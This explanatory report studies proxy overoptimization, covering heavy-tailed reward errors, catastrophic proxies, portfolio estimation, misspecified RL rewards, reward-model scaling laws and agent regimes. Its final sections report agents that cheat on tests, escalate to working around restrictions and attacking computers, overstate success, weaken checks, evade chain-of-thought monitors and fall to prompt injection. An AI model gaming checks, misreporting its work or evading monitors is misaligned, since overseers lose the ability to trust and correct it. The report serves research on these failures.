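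The paper is mainly about a safeguard used in training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's judgments, then train the chatbot to score well on it. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot's behaviour, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping the divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

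In the earlier power-law example, the probability of a score exceeding x is 1/x³. Giving 1% of the probability to outputs that score above 1,000 raises the average reward by at least 10, with a divergence of 0.15. Giving 0.01% to outputs that score above 100,000 also raises it by at least 10, but with a divergence of only 0.002. The second change leaves 99.99% of the outputs as before, so true utility need hardly change. This doesn't work with a light tail, because outputs with enormous scores are so improbable under the original chatbot that favouring them adds too much divergence.

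Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 chatbot-written texts were roughly normally distributed. The distribution of its rewards for 30,000 strings of random tokens was harder to classify. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found none with rewards large enough to exploit the penalty. Other researchers have still measured overoptimization in language models. Kwa and colleagues think it most likely occurs because the errors depend on true utility, as in the example of the middling options.

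### Ten thousand small choices

Everything so far assumes that someone draws options at random and keeps the best, but most large sets of options have more structure. Suppose a plan consists of 10,000 independent two-way choices, each of which adds either 1 or −1 to the proxy. A random plan scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 100. The best plan scores 10,000, which is 100 standard deviations above average.

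Random sampling has practically no chance of finding the best plan, since each draw has a 1 in 2^10,000 chance of being it. The best of a million random plans is about 4.86 standard deviations above average. But someone who takes the choices one at a time, and keeps whichever alternative scores higher, reaches the best plan after 10,000 comparisons. The same number of random draws would reach only 3.85 standard deviations. Both methods search the same set of options, but the second is stronger because it examines the choices separately.

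Each choice may also affect an attribute missing from the proxy. Suppose the side that raises the proxy lowers this attribute by one unit in 7,500 of the choices and raises it by one unit in the other 2,500. The proxy and the attribute then have a correlation of −0.5 across random plans. The plan with the highest proxy score puts the attribute 50 standard deviations below average. If harm again grows with the square of that distance, the plan's true utility is 100 − 0.8 × 50², or −1,900. The plan with the highest proxy score among a million random ones was still slightly better than an ordinary plan.

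True utility also starts to fall early in the search. A search that starts from an average plan makes about 5,000 improvements, each raising the proxy by 0.02 standard deviations. True utility peaks after about 125 improvements and returns to its starting level after about 250, when the proxy is about five standard deviations above average. People who had seen only random plans would have no experience of plans beyond that point, since even a million random plans would rarely include one that far from average.

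This example is as favourable to step-by-step search as possible, because no choice affects the value of another. When choices interact, the search can stop at a plan that is far worse than the best one but that no single change would improve. How far a search gets depends more on whether small improvements lead to larger ones than on how many plans exist.

### One wrong score among a million

Cross and colleagues ask how accurate a proxy must be to rule out catastrophe. In their model, the world has a fixed, finite number of states, and the true and proxy utilities each score every state from 0 to 1. Researchers can guarantee that the two utilities differ on at most a share β of the states. A proxy is again catastrophic if optimizing it drives true utility to its lowest possible value.

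By Theorem 4.1, if true utility isn't the same everywhere and no state has a perfect score of 1, a catastrophic proxy exists if and only if

β ≥ 1 / (number of states)

The proof needs only one error, which gives the worst state a proxy score of 1 and leaves all other scores unchanged. An optimizer will choose that state because no other state scores as high. An error rate below 1/N, where N is the number of states, rules this out, but only because it allows no errors at all.

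Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a railway junction where an agent sets two switches for two trains. Turning a train slows it down, and turning both makes them crash.

| Setting | True utility | Proxy utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

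The proxy is right about three settings out of four, but an agent that optimizes it causes the crash. With 20 switches there are 2²⁰ settings, or 1,048,576, and a proxy could be wrong about only one of them and still be catastrophic. A test on 10,000 settings chosen at random would miss the error 99% of the time.

Perfect states make the condition easier to meet. A proxy can't score the worst state above 1, so a catastrophic proxy must also mark down every state whose true utility is 1. If 1,000 of the million settings were perfect, a catastrophic proxy would need 1,001 errors instead of one, according to Theorem 4.2. The theorem covers true utilities with at least three different values.

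Theorem 5.1 extends the argument to worlds that vary continuously. The researchers now let the proxy differ from true utility by up to α, and guarantee that larger differences have a probability below β when they sample states from some probability density. However small α and β are, a catastrophic proxy can meet these conditions. It follows true utility almost everywhere but has a spike at the worst state, thin enough that the probability of sampling it is below β.

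As with the tradeoff proxies, these theorems give no probabilities. The worst case requires the error to fall on the worst state and lift it above every other. A single error placed at random among the million settings has a less than one in a million chance of hitting the worst one. Cross and colleagues describe the spike as "not particularly natural", and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

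Random errors are still a problem if their number grows with the number of states. Suppose each setting has a 1% chance of getting a random score between 0 and 1 instead of its true one. With two switches, the agent chooses the wrong setting about 1% of the time. With 20 switches and a best true score of 0.9, about 10,500 settings have random scores, and roughly 1,000 of those score above 0.9. The agent then almost certainly chooses one of these, so the true utility of its choice is that of a randomly chosen setting, as with Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed errors. The result could be a slow train or a crash, depending on what an ordinary setting does.

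Small errors everywhere are much safer than large errors in a few places. If no score is wrong by more than 0.05, the chosen state is at most 0.1 worse than the best one, regardless of how many states there are. This is because the best state's score can be at most 0.05 too low, and the chosen state's score at most 0.05 too high. A low error rate gives no such protection, because an optimizer picks the state with the highest score, which may be one of the few with a large error.

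The risk also depends on how thoroughly the agent searches. If a single setting out of the million has a bad error, an agent that examines 1,000 at random and takes the one with the highest score has about a 0.1% chance of coming across it, while an agent that examines them all will always choose it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) similarly distinguishes the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction from an estimate of how much optimization that would take. Cross and colleagues' theorems, like the first claim, concern the limit of unlimited optimizing power.

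### Optimized portfolios and equal shares

Investment offers a test of these ideas on real data. Harry Markowitz's theory of 1952 tells an investor to weigh a portfolio's expected return against its risk, which a simple utility function can represent:

U = μ − (γ/2)σ²

Here μ is the portfolio's average return, σ² is its variance and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The investor may know this function perfectly but has to estimate the returns, variances and correlations from past data. The set of possible portfolios is also very large, particularly if the investor can sell assets short (borrow and sell them), which gives those assets negative shares of the portfolio.

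*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) used seven sets of monthly returns to compare 14 ways of choosing a portfolio with the rule of dividing the money equally among all N assets. According to *1/N*, a 2006 draft of the study, the researchers estimated each method's inputs every month from the previous 120 months of returns. They then used the method to choose a portfolio and recorded its return in the following month.

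None of the 14 methods consistently beat equal shares. The table gives three of the draft's results for Markowitz's original method as monthly Sharpe ratios (the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation).

| Assets | Equal shares | Optimized from past data | Optimized with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US stock market | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| International stock indexes | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.21 |
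| US stocks grouped by size and value, with four factor portfolios | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

The last column shows that much better portfolios than equal shares existed. The optimizer missed them because its estimates contained errors, which it magnified. In the draft's example, two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimizer puts 635% of the money into it and −535% into the second.

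This extreme portfolio is less harmful than it looks. Its true expected return is still 8%, but its volatility is about 26% instead of 20%, so its Sharpe ratio falls by nearly a quarter. The real portfolios were far more extreme, and in the international data the share in the world index at times exceeded 100,000%.

More assets made the problem worse, because each one adds quantities to estimate. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated how much data Markowitz's method would need to beat equal shares, using figures typical of the US stock market. It would need more than 3,000 months of data with 25 assets and more than 6,000 with 50, while investors typically use 60 or 120. The optimizing methods did relatively well on a dataset with only three assets.

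Correcting the estimates as Smith and Winkler recommend helped only a little. One Bayesian method moved the expected returns toward a common value, but its portfolios stayed closer to the extreme ones than to the best ones. It had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal shares on all but one of the datasets reported in the draft. Ignoring the estimates of expected return and minimizing only risk worked better. In the international data, this kept the share in the world index between −140% and 124%. Rules that combined this approach with a ban on short selling were among the best in the study.

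*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again, no method beat equal shares on every dataset and every measure, although more methods beat them in individual cases. Markowitz's original method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on the stocks grouped by size and value with the four factors, compared with 0.19 for equal shares. On a set of industry portfolios, it had a ratio of 0.06, compared with 0.22 for equal shares.

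## What have experiments with AI systems found?

Nobody can measure a person's true utility directly, so experimenters choose one function to stand for it, optimize a different one, and record the values of both. This makes the loss easy to calculate, but the result depends on which two functions they chose. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy, or way of behaving, that earns a high total reward.

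### Easy decisions in Tetris

In Tetris, pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time into a grid 10 cells wide and 20 high. The player decides how to turn each piece and where to drop it, and every completed row disappears. Most Tetris programs score each possible placement with a weighted sum of attributes, such as the number of holes it leaves, and choose the placement with the highest score. This sum is the proxy, and the number of rows cleared before the grid fills up stands for true utility.

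Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal found in *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* (2016) that a program can usually choose well without a good set of weights. A falling piece has a median of 17 possible placements. Algorta and Şimşek report in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019) that removing every placement that another dominates leaves a median of 3, and removing every placement that another "cumulatively dominates" leaves a median of 1.

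Checking for cumulative dominance requires knowing the order of the weights but not their sizes. One option cumulatively dominates another if it is at least as good on the most important attribute, on the sum of the two most important, and so on down the list. For the tenant, flat A has running totals of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6, while flat E, the compromise at €870 and 11 km, has 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5. Anyone who ranks rent above the commute and the commute above the shops can therefore discard E, although no flat dominates it in the ordinary sense.

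The history of Tetris programs also suggests that the choice of attributes matters more than the exact weights. The best program until 2008 came from Pierre Dellacherie, who picked six attributes and tuned their weights by trial and error. He gave holes a weight four times the size of each of the other five. The program cleared 660,000 rows on average. When Szita and Lörincz used an optimization algorithm to choose weights for the same six attributes, their program averaged about 350,000. Adding two attributes, the depth of the holes and the number of rows containing them, later raised the average to 35 million. One of the programs that reached this score had weights very close to Dellacherie's.

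These comparisons are rough, because the programs did not all play by the same rules and small rule changes have large effects on scores. The scores also exaggerate differences in the quality of individual decisions. A piece fills four cells and a row has ten, so clearing 660,000 rows takes about 1.65 million pieces, and clearing 35 million takes about 88 million. Both programs therefore play well for over a million moves before losing. The maximum can be very flat for a single Tetris decision, yet a slightly higher rate of serious mistakes can still shorten the game fiftyfold.

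### Nine flawed rewards and stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested which errors in a reward still do little harm as agents become more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and diabetes treatment, and in the Atari game Riverraid. To make the agents more capable, they mainly enlarged the neural network that controls the agent, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

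| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Wrong weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Wrong weight | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Wrong measure | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Wrong scope | Yes, suddenly |
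| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Wrong weight | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Missing attribute | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Wrong weight | No |
| Riverraid | Survival with little shooting in place of points | Wrong measure | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of the patient's costs | Wrong measure | Yes |

As the networks grew, one of the four wrong weights did harm, compared with four of the five other errors. Pan and colleagues group the missing political cost with the wrong measures, but it exactly fits this report's definition of a missing attribute. The diabetes reward also leaves something out, because the true reward is the patient's expected spending, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Larger networks reduced the medical risk but used so much insulin that the patient paid more overall.

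Nine cases are too few to establish a general rule, and they have no common scale for comparing the sizes of the errors. One of the harmless wrong weights also became harmful when the researchers trained a Riverraid agent for longer instead of enlarging its network. The true reward rose at first and then fell.

The traffic simulation shows how a plausible measure, average speed, can fail. An agent controls a car that has to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. Agents with small networks merge, which slows the other cars a little, but agents with large networks stop on the ramp and never merge. This raises the average speed because the highway traffic doesn't have to make room.

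Suppose 20 cars each drive one kilometre at 20 metres per second, so every trip takes 50 seconds. If one car stops forever and the other 19 speed up to 25 metres per second, the average speed rises to 23.75, but one trip never ends. A car's speed can't fall below zero, but its trip can take any length of time, so the average speed can rise despite a loss that is as serious for the stranded passenger as a budget with no food was for the household.

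The drop is sudden because merging and stopping are different policies, and an agent doesn't move gradually from one to the other. In the fuel example, a tiny change in the weights moved the choice from one corner of the feasible set to the other. Here the weights stay fixed and the feasible set changes, because a larger network can learn policies that a smaller one can't. One of the new policies may score much better on the proxy.

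The epidemic simulation shows the same pattern, though the behavior is less bizarre than parking a car. Agents with larger networks impose restrictions earlier, before hospitals fill up. They keep both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which is all the proxy rewards. A government might find it hard to justify strict rules when the public sees few signs of illness, but the proxy doesn't account for that.

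A fall in the true reward did not always show up in the proxy reward. When the researchers gave the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. When more testing for infection gave the epidemic agent better information, the true reward fell slightly, and the proxy reward again stayed about the same.

In the game Riverraid, a wrong measure can be harmless. An agent given a proxy reward for surviving while firing few shots learns to fly well, and a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints and scores more points. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane at the start while the game clock ran, so they earned a high proxy reward without flying.

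### Correlations that disappear

Pan and colleagues ran each trained agent in these simulations 30 times and found that the proxy and the true reward usually had a strong positive correlation, even in some cases where optimizing the proxy did harm. The correlation was lower after training than near the start of it, and was negative only when the proxy used average speed in place of commute time.

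Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, based their definition of reward hacking on this observation. They begin with a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour, and require a proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under this policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than under the base policy. With a standard model of human driving as the base policy, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. Human drivers almost never wait on a ramp forever, so ordinary traffic doesn't show whether the correlation would hold if they did.

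They tested the definition in the traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulations, in chatbot training, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered to it. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The last column shows how far the true reward fell below the base policy's, divided by how much training on the true reward improved on the base policy.

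| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward | Fall ÷ possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 41 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 1.8 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 18 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | – | – |

In every case, optimizing the proxy without restraint was worse than not optimizing. In the traffic case, the harm from optimizing the proxy was 41 times the benefit from optimizing the true reward. This ratio varies greatly between cases because it depends on how bad the worst reachable situations are, as does the floor in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A penalty for departing from the base policy prevented most of the damage.

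Laidlaw and colleagues use a diabetes proxy that is roughly the reverse of the one Pan and colleagues used. The true reward is the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. The agent trained on this proxy lets the patient's blood glucose move far outside the healthy range. Together, the two studies show that neglecting either health or cost does harm in this simulator.

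The chatbot row has no figure for training on the true reward because that reward was itself a proxy. It came from a larger reward model, which was harder to exploit, but the researchers found that training could exploit it too. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose environments where other researchers had already seen reward hacking, so the table shows how much damage it can do, but not how often it happens.

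### How often does optimization turn harmful?

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often this happens in randomly generated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each environment, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimized each proxy with increasing strength.

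The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This share depends on the mixture of proxies, some of which were almost unrelated to the true reward. It also includes cases where the fall was tiny, and leaves out cases where the proxy performed poorly but never lowered the true reward.

The geometry behind these results is the same as for the tenant's weighted sum. For a given policy, let η(s, a) be how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The expected total reward is

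J = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a)

The frequencies act as attributes and the rewards act as their weights, so wrong rewards are wrong weights, sometimes on more than a thousand attributes. The feasible frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners.

The rise and fall in true utility appears even with two attributes. In Cross and colleagues' example, true utility is 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, and a + b can't exceed 1. Suppose an optimizer starts at a = b = 0 and always raises the proxy by the steepest available route. It adds two units of b for each unit of a until it reaches the limit at a = 1/3 and b = 2/3, where true utility has risen from 0 to 1.33. After that, it can raise the proxy only by exchanging a for b. It stops at b = 1, where true utility has fallen to 1.

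If the frontier is a quarter circle, the same route meets it at the proxy's best point, where a = 0.45 and b = 0.89. The search ends there instead of continuing along the frontier, so true utility never falls.

As long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch of the steepest route increases both. The route has to turn each time it reaches a new face of the polytope, and the new direction may lower true utility. This is less likely when the angle is small, for much the same reason that small errors in the weights lower utility only slightly on a rounded frontier. More optimization means more turns, and the later ones tend to be riskier. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow roughly this route, and they found that true utility fell less in agents that put little value on later rewards.

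These experiments show that overoptimization can occur even when no attribute is missing. However, the worlds are small and their rewards are limited, so they contain nothing like a trip that never ends.

### Optimizing against a learned reward

The reward models used to train chatbots have no list of attributes to check for omissions. Collecting enough human judgments to measure overoptimization would also be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used another model in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

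The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, to represent true utility. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a chatbot against the smaller models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself.

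With both methods, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized chatbot and the original, the gold score gained is close to

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α mainly sets the speed of the early improvement, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β.

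The divergence from best-of-n sampling is about log n − 1, so it grows slowly, from 5.9 for 1,000 answers to 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000 well. If a reward model's gold score peaked at 1,000 answers, the formula predicts that the score would not fall back to its starting point until about 50 billion. With a flawed reward model, sampling more answers can therefore stop helping long before best-of-n does worse than the original chatbot. Reinforcement learning can move further from the original chatbot, because each step starts from the chatbot that the previous step produced.

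Comparing the two methods also shows why divergence is a poor measure of search strength. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. At the same proxy score, the two methods gave far more similar results, though the gold score reached a somewhat higher peak with reinforcement learning.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, which makes the eventual decline weaker. Both α and β changed smoothly enough with reward model size that the height of the peak could be predicted. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than guessing. Making the chatbot larger had little effect on overoptimization. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at nearly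 the same divergence.

This last result seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found that larger agents did more harm. The traffic agent needed a larger network to discover that it could stop on the ramp, whereas both chatbots could presumably already write the kinds of answers that the reward model scored too highly. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, though, and they don't think either chatbot could deliberately manipulate its reward model.

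Normally distributed noise in the reward model can't explain the peak, because it would let the gold score rise forever. Gao and colleagues attribute the peak mostly to the extremal Goodhart effect, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Their experiment can't detect damage to things that people care about but the gold model doesn't measure, so it probably misses some of the harm.

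Later studies found the same rise and fall when developers train a chatbot on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their own experiment asks how far more data can postpone the peak. In a simplified model where the true values of answers are normally distributed, they prove that

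gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If p is 1, then 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow at most 5.2. Five hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by little more than a third.

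The ceiling explains why gains stop, but not why the true score then falls. It applies no matter how well the developers use the data, because an optimizer can't reliably find the best of a billion answers using comparisons of only a few thousand.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and let them choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The results therefore support strongly diminishing returns much more firmly than they support the square root. The pattern also held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although the curves fitted slightly less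 well.

### Language models with several goals

All the agents described so far optimized a wrong function. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models given the right function would follow it. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models that are far weaker than current ones. Each model attempted four tasks ten times each, with 100 steps per attempt, and received its reward in text after every step.

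In one task, both models had to keep a single quantity near a target despite random changes, and they mostly succeeded. Another task involved two such quantities, and the reward was lower for too much as well as too little. Both models often started well but then began to consume far too much of one quantity. In one run, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second quantity, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units a step. The quantity ended up almost 11,000 units above its target.

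In another task, the models divided up to 10 units a step between two goods with diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with nearly even splits, moved through 6–4, 7–3 and 8–2, and gave everything to the first good from step 11 on. It finished with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. If the value of each good were the logarithm of its total, this would be as good as having 407 units of each, while an even split would have given 615 of each. A hint about the need for balance helped considerably, but GPT-4o mini still abandoned one good by step 6 in one run with the hint.

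Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimizer. They suggest that training may combine several goals linearly, which would favour concentrating on one, or that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions. Copying seems the better explanation for the run with 325 units, because every increase lowered the model's reward. An optimizer of that reward, or of almost any function close to it, would have stopped.

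*BioBlue* is therefore weak evidence about what strong optimization of a wrong utility function does, but better evidence that stating the goals correctly doesn't guarantee balanced behaviour. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because it presents selected runs without total scores, and some runs went well to the end. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a longer account by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, points to a similar result from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Every model tested there had some runs that went off course, and these failures had no clear connection to how full the model's working memory was.

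A milder case, from an AI system that designs DNA sequences, looks more like a missing attribute. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) includes an analysis of one round of a search for sequences that are active in liver cells but not in two other cell types. A combined score for this selectivity rose strongly, but the sequences became slightly less stable and had fewer of the short patterns typical of liver genes. The analysis recommends adding objectives for stability and these patterns, with a penalty if the pattern score drops below about 0.93 to 0.95. The losses were modest, and a person could still revise the objectives before the next round.

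### Error, search strength and outcome

The experiments measure search strength in different ways, so the rows below don't form a single scale.

| Error | Search strength | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Inexact weights in the right order (Tetris) | Best of about 17 placements | Usually one clear choice, but rare mistakes add up over a long game |
| Wrong weights (traffic, epidemic, Riverraid) | Networks 100 to 10,000 times larger | No fall in three of four cases and a sudden fall in one; longer training harmed one of the three |
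| Random wrong weights on every action (small random worlds) | From random behaviour to the proxy's optimum | A rise and then a fall in 19.3% of cases |
| Missing political cost (epidemic) | Larger networks | A sudden fall |
| Average speed in place of commute time (traffic) | Larger networks | A sudden fall when the car stops merging |
| Learned reward model (chatbot) | Best of up to 60,000 answers, or reinforcement learning | A rise, a peak and a fall, with a weaker decline for larger reward models |
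| Learned reward model with more data (chatbot) | Best of up to 8,192 answers | A higher peak, with strongly diminishing returns |
| None in the stated reward (language models with two goals) | 100 steps | Balance in some runs and extreme neglect of one goal in others |

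## Which regime do today's AI agents occupy?

Moderate errors in the utility function cause little loss in a robust regime, but in an extreme regime, optimizing the proxy drives neglected attributes to their limits and causes large losses. An AI agent's regime depends on its situation as well as its model, because the same model can rank three flats or rewrite a company's software.

An agent's regime depends mostly on which options it searches, how strongly it searches them, what its objective omits, and how far the omitted attributes can move before someone intervenes. Intervention often limits how far an attribute falls, as the floor does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Even if an attribute could fall very far, a person who notices in time can stop it much sooner.

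| Kind of agent | Options it searches | Search strength | Common omissions | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks a fixed menu | A list that someone else drew up | Scores every option | An attribute nobody thought of | The worst option on the list |
| Shops or books | Everything on sale, and every action its accounts permit | Dozens or hundreds of offers | The seller's honesty, refund terms, privacy | Spending limits, refunds, the user's approval |
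| Writes its own plans | Any sequence of commands | Usually a few familiar plans, more if those fail | Side effects and unstated rules | Permissions and monitoring |
| Training process | Every policy the network can represent | Very many small improvements | Whatever the reward doesn't measure | Tests before release |
| Works against an automatic checker | Every program or proof it can write | Many cheap attempts | Whatever the checker doesn't check | Someone reading the result |

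### Fixed menus and open markets

A program that asks the tenant for weights and then ranks three flats is in the robust regime. It searches exhaustively, but at worst it recommends the worst of the three. A tenant who forgets to mention the commute can still lose at most €360 a month, whether a person or a machine does the arithmetic, and can visit the flat before signing a lease.

This protection weakens if the available options change in response to the formula. Suppose most tenants in a city use the same program, which ignores damp. A landlord can then move up the ranking by spending money on lowering the rent, but not by spending it on curing damp, so the flats on the list gradually get damper even though the formula stays the same.

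Personal agents that shop and book don't choose from a fixed list of options. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, describes Dots, a product that runs on Astra, as always-on agents "built to handle everything".

A wider search can make such an agent's choices worse. Suppose 1% of the flats advertised online don't exist, and their fake listings quote the lowest rents and ask for a deposit. An agent told to find the cheapest flat will pick a fake whenever its search includes one. This happens about 10% of the time if it looks at 10 listings and 95% of the time if it looks at 300. A tenant who looks at only ten listings rarely needs to specify that the flat must exist.

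Sellers and fraudsters can also plant instructions on a web page to take over any agent that reads it, an attack called prompt injection. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. If each attack had an independent chance of success, an agent that met 100 of them would resist them all 81% of the time, compared with 2% at the earlier rate. Even so, an agent that browses all day for millions of users will meet many attacks.

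The user's possible losses depend mostly on what the agent may do without asking. A spending limit of €200 caps the loss from a bad purchase at €200, and a refund may recover even that. The user cannot take back a sent email or a disclosed passport number. OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make unauthorized transactions or lose data in realistic tests. OpenAI also reports that it monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' copies of Astra use tools. Errors in ordinary, capped purchases should therefore mostly lose the user little money. Access to a user's email and documents is riskier, because it lets the agent affect things that the user never thought to mention.

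### Agents that write their own plans

A language-model agent writes its next step as text, carries it out, reads the result and repeats. With 100 possible commands at each step, there are 100⁵⁰ possible 50-step plans, far too many to examine. The agent usually considers only a few, which tend to resemble plans people have written because the model learned from human text.

This habit supplies much of what the instructions leave out. Someone who asks an agent to make a program run faster doesn't usually add that the program must still give the right answers, or that the agent mustn't shut down a colleague's programs to free up the computer. Most plans that people write meet both conditions. If an agent drew three ordinary plans at random and took the one with the highest score, that plan would on average score only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and selection that weak usually does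 limited harm even when the score is a poor proxy.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes toward a goal without consistently maximizing any utility function. Exact maximization takes too much computation for any physical system, so humans are pseudo-agents at best. Grace imagines a weaker kind, built from a huge number of if-then rules, that reliably tidies a house but never looks for strange new ways to make houses tidy. Customers might prefer this kind if strong maximizers cause trouble whenever their goals are slightly wrong, although harm to other people would not deter them in the same way.

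An agent can also use a score without trying to maximize it. A tenant might visit five flats and take the one that feels best. Another might try to feel as strongly as possible that they have found a good flat, and could get that feeling from a persuasive estate agent or a few drinks. Only the second tenant has a reason to look for things that produce the feeling without a good flat.

However, considering only a few plans does not protect against errors if the process that suggests them already favours bad ones. Recent agents also don't always keep to familiar plans. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents often escalate when an easy way of cheating on a task is blocked. They have gone from looking up leaked answers to decoding a test's files and working around restrictions, and in at least one case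 to attacking other organizations' computers. On one benchmark, some models that behaved well on the standard tasks began to cheat on harder versions.

Search strength therefore varies from task to task, even for the same agent. The agent stops searching when a familiar plan works, as it does on easy tasks, but on hard tasks the familiar plans fail and the agent moves on to plans that few people would write. Human habits may therefore offer the least protection on hard tasks, which are the ones people most want a capable agent to do.

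Cheating happens in ordinary use too. Rogero cites an analysis by the research organization Transluce, which searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. At that rate, a programmer who ran ten sessions a day would see such a case about once a week. Newer models may do better. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

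A programmer can usually undo a bad change to a file if someone notices it. Rogero reports that in 2026 OpenAI's models misused an internal software system for more than two months, and the company found out only when the system crashed. Bad changes may also become harder to notice. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, the working notes that monitors read. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when instructed to.

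Most of these tasks end within hours or days, which also limits the damage. Grace compares them to a timed chess game, in which a player who cares only about winning has no reason to use the time to gather resources. An agent with a deadline and a small task has little use for a plan that produces results in ten years. An always-on agent with standing instructions has less of this protection.

### Training as a search

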